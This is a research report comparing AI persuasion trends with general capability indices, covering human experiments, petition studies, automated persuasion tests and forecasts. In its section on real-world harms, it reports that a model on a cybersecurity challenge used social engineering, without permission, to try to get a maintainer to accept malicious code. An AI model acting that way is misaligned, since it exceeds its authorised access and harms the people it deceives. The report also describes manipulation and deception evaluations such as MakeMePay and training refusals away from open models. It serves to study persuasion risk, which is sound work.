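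The record has risen in nearly a straight line. Epoch AI calculates that it has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without that kind of reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year. Epoch's newer trend line, based on models released up to June 2026, predicts a score of 165.6 for 10 September, almost exactly what Astra scored. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 points would take a model from 50% to about 80%.

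Time horizons have grown quickly too. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of October, gives 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. METR last logged an update in May, so none of these rates include Astra or its rivals.

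Astra solved 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That tier can therefore measure little further progress.

The pace may still be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

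High scores don't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that now top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why the scales don't convert

If listeners start at an average of 48 on an opinion scale that ends at 100, no persuader can move them by more than 52 points. The strongest combination in the British experiments of 2024 and 2025 moved them by 15.9 points, so the end of the scale isn't yet what limits persuasion. The more important limit is how far people will change their minds in a nine-minute conversation, and nobody knows how far that is. AI persuasion could still improve a lot on this measure if the limit is 50 points, but only slightly if it is 18, however capable the models become.

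Benchmarks also have an upper limit, but Epoch can add harder ones as the old ones saturate. Persuasion researchers could similarly add harder positions, since the Yale experiments showed that some positions are much harder to argue than others. If many models argued overlapping sets of positions, Epoch's method could estimate each position's difficulty and give each model a persuasion score. The existing experiments have too few models and positions in common for this.

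Time horizons have no upper limit, which distorts comparisons in the opposite direction. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out three months later with a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all earlier progress combined, but it is just over one doubling. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, but any quantity that keeps doubling will produce comparisons like this.

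Percentage gains can't be compared either, because Epoch chose the starting point of its scale for convenience. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index, 7% higher than the 129.1 of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same two models would score 37.6 and 29.1, and the gain would be 29%. A statement such as "persuasion rose by 49% while general capability rose by 7%" is therefore meaningless, even if both numbers are correct.

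We can compare the shape of each trend, the order in which AI overtakes skilled people at different tasks, and whether models that improve in one ability also improve in the other.

### Gains from compute

Persuasion and general capability both show diminishing returns to extra compute, in much the same way, so diminishing returns in persuasion do not necessarily mean that it is falling behind.

The following table is this report's own calculation. The index column uses Epoch AI's scores for two generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took ten times as much compute to train as the one with seven billion. The persuasion column uses results for the chat-tuned models from the first British experiment.

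| Training compute (operations) | Index points per tenfold increase | Persuasion points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Up to roughly 7 × 10²³ | 15.2 (Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters) | 2.5 |
| From there to 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 (Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters) | 1.4 |

In both columns, the gain per tenfold increase fell by a little under half. The close match is partly luck, since the 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model's index score runs from 104 to 121 and the persuasion column depends on four models. The Llama 2 models also cover only the upper part of the first range. Still, there is no sign in the table that persuasion flattens sooner than general capability.

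If extra compute brings diminishing returns for both persuasion and general capability, something besides scale must also be driving the index's fast growth. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Both had the same pre-training, but R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1. At the rate for Llama 3.1, gaining those 6.6 points through scale alone would take about seven times as much compute. Persuasion has also gained a lot from post-training, as the two versions of Qwen1.5-72B showed.

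Post-training can quickly improve either persuasion or reasoning, but training that improves one may not improve the other. Developers can train reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs or programs. No such check exists for persuasion, and a reward model that predicts people's reactions is only a rough substitute.

### Gains between model releases

Researchers have tracked general capability in detail over time, but they have measured persuasion only in scattered experiments. A partial solution is to look up the index scores of models compared in the same persuasion experiment. The table below, another original calculation, does this for the British experiments.

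| Comparison | Gain on the index | Gain in persuasive effect | Persuasion gain per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters, first experiment | 13.6 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| The same two models, second experiment | 13.6 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) to GPT-4.5, third experiment | 8.6 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) to Grok-3, third experiment | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

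The researchers lightly trained the Llama models, but their index scores are for Meta's own versions. The rows for the third experiment use the results with the information prompt.

The more capable model was also more persuasive in every row, but the ratio of persuasion gain to capability gain varies almost fivefold. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 have similar index scores, yet GPT-4.5's lead in persuasion over GPT-4o was more than three times as large as Grok-3's. When the same pair of Llama models was compared twice, the second gap in persuasion was half as large as the first. These differences are too large for the table to establish a typical ratio or show whether it is rising or falling.

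The table omits the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the most useful model for this comparison, because Epoch doesn't list an index score for it. That release was as persuasive as GPT-4.5, at 15.4 points. The closest version Epoch lists, from November 2024, scored 129.4, hardly more than the August release. If the March version would score about the same, persuasion rose by five points with almost no gain in general capability, but if it would score much higher, the two may have risen together.

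OpenAI's tests with posts from r/ChangeMyView cover a longer period and include GPT-3.5. On Epoch's index, three versions of GPT-3.5 average about 115, GPT-4o scored about 129 and o1 scored about 143, a rise of roughly 14 points at each step.

Persuasion improved less from GPT-4o to o1 than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's replies beat 38% of the human ones, or odds of about 0.6 to 1. GPT-4o's beat at least 80%, or odds of at least 4 to 1. Epoch's formula is based on the assumption that equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, which here is about 6.5. On that assumption, an equal step from GPT-4o to o1 should have raised the odds to 26 to 1, which means beating 96% of human replies. o1's actual result was in the high 80s.

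That could mean that persuasion stopped following general capability once models learned to reason step by step, or that models were already close to the test's maximum score. The calculation depends on which version of GPT-3.5 OpenAI used, since Epoch's scores for the three versions range from 113 to 118.

The British contests with expert debaters and canvassers allow a more recent comparison. The first experiment probably used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which average about 140 on the index. The third probably used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which average about 155. AI's persuasive effect was 12.9 points in the first experiment and 12.8 in the third.

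If persuasion had risen by 0.26 points per index point, as in the first row of the table, the newer models should have been almost four points more persuasive, and the experiments would probably have detected that gain. At 0.12 points per index point, the gain would have been less than two points, which could easily have gone undetected. So persuasion may have stalled while the index rose by more than a year's worth of progress, or it may have risen too slowly for the experiments to detect.

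### Distance from skilled people

Persuasion can be compared with reasoning and coding by measuring each against human performance. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models against people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts. They passed the experts in early 2024 and scored about 60% higher by 2025.

Persuasion followed a similar path over the later part of that period. In spring 2024, the best models wrote political messages about as persuasive as human-written ones. By late 2025, AI's persuasive effect in typed conversation was about 55% larger than elite debaters'. By this standard, persuasion kept up with one of the fastest-moving areas of scientific knowledge.

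The similarity is suggestive, but the comparison is rough. The persuasion studies differed from one another in both format and human opponents, and a 55% lead in opinion change isn't equivalent to a 60% lead in correct answers. The biology experts scored only 38%, so even a perfect score would put a model only about 160% ahead of them.

Other abilities reached expert level later than persuasion or still haven't. In 2025, the institute first tested a model that could complete a cybersecurity task requiring over ten years of human experience, but the best models that year completed apprentice-level tasks only half the time. Of the software tasks that take a person an hour, the best models completed almost none in late 2023 and just over 40% in mid-2025. So in 2025, models compared better with experts at persuasion than at these skills. Since then, models have improved greatly at mathematics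 and coding, while the persuasion experiments show no clear gain.

The comparison also depends on how speed is treated. METR gives a model no credit for finishing faster than a person, but AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace. If persuasion studies also gave no credit for speed, late-2025 AI would score level with champion debaters instead of well ahead of them.

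Differences in marking may also make coding look further ahead than it is. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Persuasion has no easy version that a computer can mark, because the result always depends on how a person reacts. Comparing persuasion with the kind of work Hong tested would probably show a smaller gap than comparing it with FrontierMath.

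### Does persuasion share the common factor?

Benchmark scores share a common factor, which an index of general capability measures. Researchers studying "observational scaling laws" estimate this factor from existing models' scores and use it to predict how well models will do at other tasks. If persuasion depends on the same factor, a model's index score should predict its persuasive effect.

Epoch has scored all seven models in the Yale experiments, which allows a small test of whether general capability predicts persuasion. The correlation between index score and persuasive effect, calculated for this report and averaged over the two policy positions, was 0.05 in August 2025 and −0.07 in November. A correlation of zero would mean that general capability does not help predict persuasion at all.

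But each correlation depends on only four models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, nearly the full possible range. The models were also too similar for a good test. Those in the November experiment scored between 147 and 153 on the index. At the rates from the Llama comparisons, a six-point difference on the index would add 0.8 to 1.6 points of opinion change, but the margins of error on the November averages were six points or more.

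The connection is clear over a wider range of models. In the first British experiment, the largest model was far more persuasive than the smallest. A persuader has to write coherently, stay on topic and know something about the issue, and the shared factor surely includes these skills. Among models that have them, differences in persuasiveness may depend more on training and style. That would explain why, among leading models, the company that made a model predicts its persuasiveness better than the index does. Chance and the narrow range of index scores could also produce this pattern.

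Uneven progress is normal even among the skills that the index tests. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on software engineering, at 167, despite a lower overall score. The comparison also depends on the choice of tests, since the two models have the same score on a different index of coding ability, from Artificial Analysis (2026). If mathematics and coding can differ by six points in one model, a skill that the index doesn't test could differ by more.

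The shift to reasoning models may have widened that gap. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Many of the benchmarks researchers introduced around that time test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from a change in what the index measures. If so, the gap may have widened because of gains concentrated in subjects with checkable answers, rather than a general improvement that persuasion didn't share.

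### Evidence from emotional support

Work on other social skills gives some idea of how far general capability carries over. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, tested 49 models from eight families on conversations about subjects such as grief and loneliness. In each three-turn conversation, GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support, and another model scored the tested model's replies from 1 to 10 on several behaviours.

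The leading models did worst at withholding advice when they should. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for this behaviour fell by 2.44 points, while the index rose from 138 to 150. The average across all nine behaviours fell by only 0.32, so the decline is easy to miss in the overall score.

Newer generations tended to improve at holding back advice, and this was the only one of the six most recent transitions in which the score fell. But larger models were not reliably better at it than smaller ones, and reasoning did not clearly help. When Huang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, the average difference was 0.17 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.57. Similarly, OpenAI found that reasoning models did about as well as GPT-4o at persuasion.

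Holding back advice is a different skill from persuasion, however, and may even make a model less persuasive. Models in the British experiments were least persuasive when they drew out the listener's views before arguing, and GPT-5's conversations in the Yale study stood out for urging people to act. A model that gives a grieving person too much advice might therefore be good at getting people to sign a petition.

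AI judges also gave the scores, and their ratings agreed only weakly with people's. On a set of human conversations, the correlation was about 0.40, and only 0.15 with a method that handles tied ratings better. People often disagree with each other about emotional support, so the judges may not be much worse than a human panel. But persuasion researchers can measure whether a listener's opinion changed, while Huang and colleagues had no comparable outcome to check.

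They also tested whether GPT-5 had lost the ability to hold back advice or just wasn't using it. When they told it to listen instead of trying to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, passing GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5's persuasiveness in the Yale experiments also depended heavily on its instructions. One ability can therefore appear to grow faster than another because of how researchers prompted the models, even if both improved at the same rate.

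## Do the experiments overstate or understate what AI persuasion can do?

Most persuasion results so far come from people who agreed to join a study, spent a few minutes on one text or conversation and then stated an opinion. Even if that setting inflates persuasion, comparisons over time can still be accurate. If it doubles the measured effect of every model, the percentage growth is still correct. The measured trend becomes inaccurate when the distortion changes between model generations, for example because newer models refuse more often.

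### How many people would talk to the chatbot?

Researchers usually pay their participants. In the British experiments of 2024 and 2025, people could collect their fee after two turns, yet the average conversation lasted seven. The fee is therefore a better explanation for why people started talking than for why they continued. Outside a study, a campaign has to get people to start, and some may object to being approached by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research relies on enforced exposure and ignores whether people see such outreach as legitimate.

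In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the Yale team's earlier study with older Claude models, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a bot. It reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote two or more. This result is widely repeated as only 73 of about 8,000 people agreeing to discuss politics with an AI, but most of the others scrolled past an advertisement rather than turning down a conversation.

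In the Yale survey experiments, a chatbot and a human-made video each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 points, and about five of those points remained five weeks later. If the 73 people responded like the survey participants, the lasting effect would average 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

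Chen and colleagues also estimate that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This ranking depends on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect in a real campaign, while the video would keep only 1% of the effect it had in a survey. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners estimated the video's figure at between 1% and 60%, with a median of 14%. At the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530.

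### Why is there so little sign of AI persuasion in the world?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, the effect should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily. In key races, they also did about four points worse than the polls predicted, when effective AI messaging should have helped them do better.

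But an AI-generated video is still an advertisement, and AI has done best in conversation. Tadepalli's example of chatbots that canvassed voters by text message is closer to the experiments. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations per million voters targeted. Even if one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain at most 340 votes per million, or 0.03 percentage points, which is too small for any poll to detect.

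The midterms therefore support Tadepalli's claim that AI had little influence, but they don't show that AI is unpersuasive once people listen. Whether having little influence counts as a failure of persuasion depends on the definition. Simon treats persuasiveness as the easy part; getting attention is harder, and changing an established view is harder still. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, including capturing attention, building relationships and influencing whole populations. On that definition, Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect is visible in the world.

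Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above two on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many of the operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. OpenAI may catch the clumsy operations and miss the good ones, but this possibility deserves little weight because it would fit almost any evidence.

A stronger reply is that many people already ask chatbots political questions. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one for political information. Americans seem less interested. In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles.

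These people want information, and chatbots are not normally instructed to persuade them. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has their attention and could change those instructions. Getting attention is therefore much harder for a campaign that starts without an audience than for an AI company.

Some harms also require persuading only one person. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Without permission, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Election results and the reach of social media posts would not reveal this kind of persuasion.

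### Do changed opinions lead to changed behaviour?

Experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 tested chatbots on voters during real elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

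The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Scientific American reports that the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. This may be because people are harder to persuade about a choice they have considered for months, such as Trump or Harris, than about a less familiar question. If so, experiments on obscure policies overstate what AI can do in a major election. The experiments also measured stated preferences, and people may not vote accordingly.

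*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a model tried to get each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. It had instructions not to reveal that aim. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political. Everyone could then sign the petition with their name and email address. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

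The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026, 9,950 participants). Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share rose from about 21% to about 40%. That gain matches the second experiment, not the average of the two.

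In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while signatures nearly doubled. Measuring only opinions would have made these conversations look weak. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, so the models raised signatures largely by getting sympathetic people to act rather than by converting opponents.

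The information prompt was again among the most effective at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that results based on attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. The correlations alone are weak evidence, because with so few data points the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.55 and from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal with the information prompt is more convincing, because each strategy was tested on about a thousand people.

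If opinion and action respond to different things, AI's effect on one could grow while its effect on the other stays flat. The two experiments allow a rough comparison over time because both used the information prompt. The prompt's effect on signatures rose from about 12 to 16 points as newer Claude and Gemini models replaced older ones. But the increase is about as large as its margin of error, and the researchers also changed two of the eight issues.

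Signing a petition is easy, especially when the form is already on the screen. The stakes were also small in the earlier donation experiment with professional canvassers. Neither result shows that AI could change riskier or more expensive decisions. Both studies measured actions rather than just stated opinions, but the participants had already agreed to take part, so we still don't know whether AI could get people's attention in the first place.

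### What ethical experiments leave out

Researchers generally can't let a model invent a life story, exploit someone's distress or hide the experiment from its subjects. People who use AI for fraud or propaganda don't have these limits. One group at the University of Zurich ignored them and covertly posted comments written by language models, including GPT-4o, on r/ChangeMyView, the forum whose posts OpenAI used in its tests.

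Linch reports that the AI accounts on Reddit were more successful at changing minds than 98% of real users. OpenAI's own test placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, and Linch suggests that ordinary experiments may not bring out all of a model's persuasive ability. But OpenAI's test compares individual replies, while the Reddit figure ranks accounts against users. A consistently good account could beat nearly every user overall even if its individual replies beat human ones much less often.

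The experiment was seriously unethical. The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were talking to AI. The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so its success rate is much less reliable than a published result that others could check.

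Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, since harmful persuasion will also be dishonest. The experiment was certainly more realistic than most in one respect, because nobody paid the users to be there. But these users had invited others to change their minds, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

The Reddit result also doesn't show that the lies caused the persuasion. In the first Yale survey experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI. The effects on the two groups differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Claiming to be human had no measurable effect on its own, though an invented biography that fits the argument might have one.

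Experiments can also understate persuasion because models refuse some tasks, especially those involving fraud or misinformation. A low score may then reflect refusals rather than weak persuasive ability. Someone with an open model could train the refusals away, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with Llama.

Published studies also lag behind new models. The newest models in the petition study and the British contests came out in early 2026, before the two models that now top Epoch's index, so these studies can't show whether the rapid progress in mathematics and coding since then has carried over to persuasion.

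The largest gap in the research may be long relationships with chatbots. Nearly all of the evidence comes from single conversations, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot every day. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users learn to trust them. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that in the AI Security Institute's long-term studies, people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. That suggests dependence, but it doesn't show that a companion can change someone's politics. Familiarity could also make chatbots less persuasive, since Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as quiz takers gained experience with it.

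### What goes wrong when AI replaces the listeners?

Automated tests avoid some of these problems. Researchers can run them the day a model comes out and can include deception that would be unethical to try on people. In most of these tests, one language model tries to persuade another, and in others, a language model judges how persuasive a text is.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave repeatable results was only 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, because when the researchers split the items in each of those eight tests in half, the two halves gave mostly consistent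 results.

The simulated listener is one source of uncertainty. In one test, models tried to persuade two characters, both played by GPT-4.1-mini, to eat less meat. One character was easy to persuade and the other was hard. The models' rankings with the two characters had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. Each model had only 40 conversations per character, so some of this difference is chance. In two other tests, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model, and the new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 with the old ones.

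Scores from tests with a simulated listener could also level off while models keep getting better at persuading people. If GPT-4.1-mini gives in to any competent argument, the test can't distinguish a good persuader from an excellent one. Dementaviciute and colleagues acknowledge that a weak listener may compress the differences between strong models.

On one test of AI judges, GPT-4o agreed with human raters 77% of the time about which of two texts was more persuasive. That makes it a reasonable substitute for them, but Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes minds, which would be a problem even for an AI judge that always agreed with human raters.

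In the same talk, Gausen argues that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the arguments' effect depends on who reads them and what that person already believes. She thinks randomised trials with people are the best way to measure influence.

### Does the choice of test change the link with general capability?

It can even reverse it. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored all 15 models on two standard benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions, and averaged the results. This table shows how closely that average matched each persuasion ranking:

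| What the model has to do | What produces the score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win support for a claim about society or politics | Simulated listener's opinion | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | AI judge | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated listener's intentions | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Model trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
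| Make someone say a codeword without noticing (MakeMeSay) | Simulated listener's words and an AI judge | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | AI judge | 0.50 |
| Con someone out of money (MakeMePay) | Simulated listener's payments | −0.04 |
| Argue for a false answer | Simulated listener's answer | −0.57 |

With 15 models, chance alone usually produces a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52, so the first five results and the last are probably real.

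More capable models did worse at arguing for false answers mainly because they declined more often. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but 64% of the time it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. More capable models did better when scored only on such attempts. The same test can therefore show persuasion rising or falling with capability, depending on whether researchers count refusals and corrections as failures.

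If each generation is better at deceiving people but also more likely to refuse, the scores of released models could stay flat or fall while the underlying ability grows. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay.

The 0.90 in the first row may also overstate the link, because the listener was a language model, which may respond to thorough, well-organised arguments more reliably than people do. Across conditions in the petition study, how much people said they had learned from a conversation correlated closely with changes in opinion, but not at all with signatures.

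Part of the link also comes from including very weak models. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between tests was zero. The tests ranked these five inconsistently even though, unlike the leading models in the Yale experiments, they were not especially close in capability.

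## What does uneven progress mean for forecasts of persuasion risk?

Among leading models, a general capability index has been a poor guide to persuasiveness, so forecasters can't use it to predict how persuasive AI will be in 2029. They would have to extrapolate from persuasion results instead. Several factors could make that trend flatter or steeper, and the evidence for most of them is limited.

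### What could slow persuasion down

Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but no experiment has found such a limit. The strongest conditions in the 2025 British experiments and the AI persuaders in the later contests with experts all had effects between about 13 and 16 points. This similarity could be an early sign of a limit, but the prompts, listeners and issues differed too much to tell.

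There is better evidence that adding information has diminishing returns. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of fact-checkable claims, so each tripling of claims was associated with about the same gain. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted one, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 111 claims per conversation. At the same number of words per claim, that is roughly 5,700 words, or 24 minutes of reading at a typical 240 words a minute, while the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A model therefore can't keep becoming more persuasive by adding claims, though it could still improve by choosing better ones.

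Running out of true claims may not limit persuasion much. Across the conditions in those contests, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The third obstacle is that success at persuasion is harder to measure than success in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked automatically. Reward models for persuasion need data from conversations with people, which is scarce, partly because some of it is deliberately withheld. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the expert contests because they often contain personal data and because people could use transcripts annotated with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models.

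Developers can train persuasive models on simulated listeners instead of people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a method that probes the simulated listener's private belief after each turn and rewards the persuader for changing it, instead of waiting until the conversation ends. The trained persuader also did well against listener models it had not encountered in training, but recent work on how models influence one another gives some reason to doubt that it would do well against people.

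### When the listener is another model

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's label and explanation, then had it label the text again. They scored influence from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model always switches its label).

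Scores depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. Models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 as listeners and 0.10 as speakers. Excluding pairings of a model with itself, larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones from the same family.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports equally uneven results for newer models. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 had no effect on GPT-5.4 Mini and shifted Gemma 4 slightly away from the intended position. In another, Gemini 3.1 strongly persuaded Gemma 4.

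The persuader still matters when the listeners are people. In the expert contests, laypeople had an effect of 4.7 points, compared with about 13 for AI on the same issues. Random assignment gave each persuader a similar mix of listeners, so differences between listeners largely averaged out. Laustsen and colleagues' speakers were also fairly similar, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a wider range of speakers might have produced a wider range of scores.

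The models' opinions were also unusually easy to change. When Laustsen and colleagues removed a Qwen model's own earlier answer from its prompt, a Llama model's influence over it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. That result doesn't carry over to people, because a persuader can't delete their existing opinions before starting to argue. The warning about training does still apply, since a persuader that practises on one simulated listener may mostly be learning about that listener.

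### What could speed it up

A company with millions of users can observe real reactions, so it doesn't need simulated listeners. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has already trained a model this way for advertising. Meta started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. It collected past cases in which advertisers had changed only the wording of an ad, and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce wordings that the reward model scored highly.

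In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one of the same size that only imitated good advertisements. The new model raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7% in relative terms, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. The p-value was 0.03, so the true gain could be quite small.

The researchers trained on clicks because purchases, which advertisers care about, are too rare to train on easily. An AI company that wanted to change political opinions would have even more trouble measuring its goal. It can see whether a user keeps talking or follows a link, but not whether the user still holds the new opinion a month later. The advertising result shows that training on real reactions works at scale for a simple action, but it is conjecture that the same method would work as well for beliefs.

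Any persuasive gains from memory and long relationships are even more speculative. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a persuader that would talk to the same person over several years and store past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked and what the person has conceded. The personalisation in the British experiments, which added less than half a point on average, was much less detailed.

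But studies of people have not yet shown that such memory makes a persuader more effective. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 people through ten sessions with an agent that remembered them. People who felt remembered went on to disclose more about themselves, which made later sessions more enjoyable. The study measured the relationship rather than persuasion. *Talk2AI* (2026) is more relevant because it had 770 Italian adults take part in persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, but it mainly provides a dataset for others to analyse.

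Repeated conversations could increase AI's influence even if models don't become more persuasive. In the British follow-up, 36% of GPT-4o's 8.8-point effect remained after a month. Suppose a person has one such conversation every month, each adds 8.8 points, and 36% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect would level off at about 14 points just after each conversation and about 5 points just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which nobody has tested.

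There is even less evidence on persuasion by voice. In an experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with an AI, which moved their opinions more than a control conversation did. That is too few people to show whether voice is more persuasive than text. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that the AI almost always flattered or agreed with people in spoken conversations, which changed how they experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions moved.

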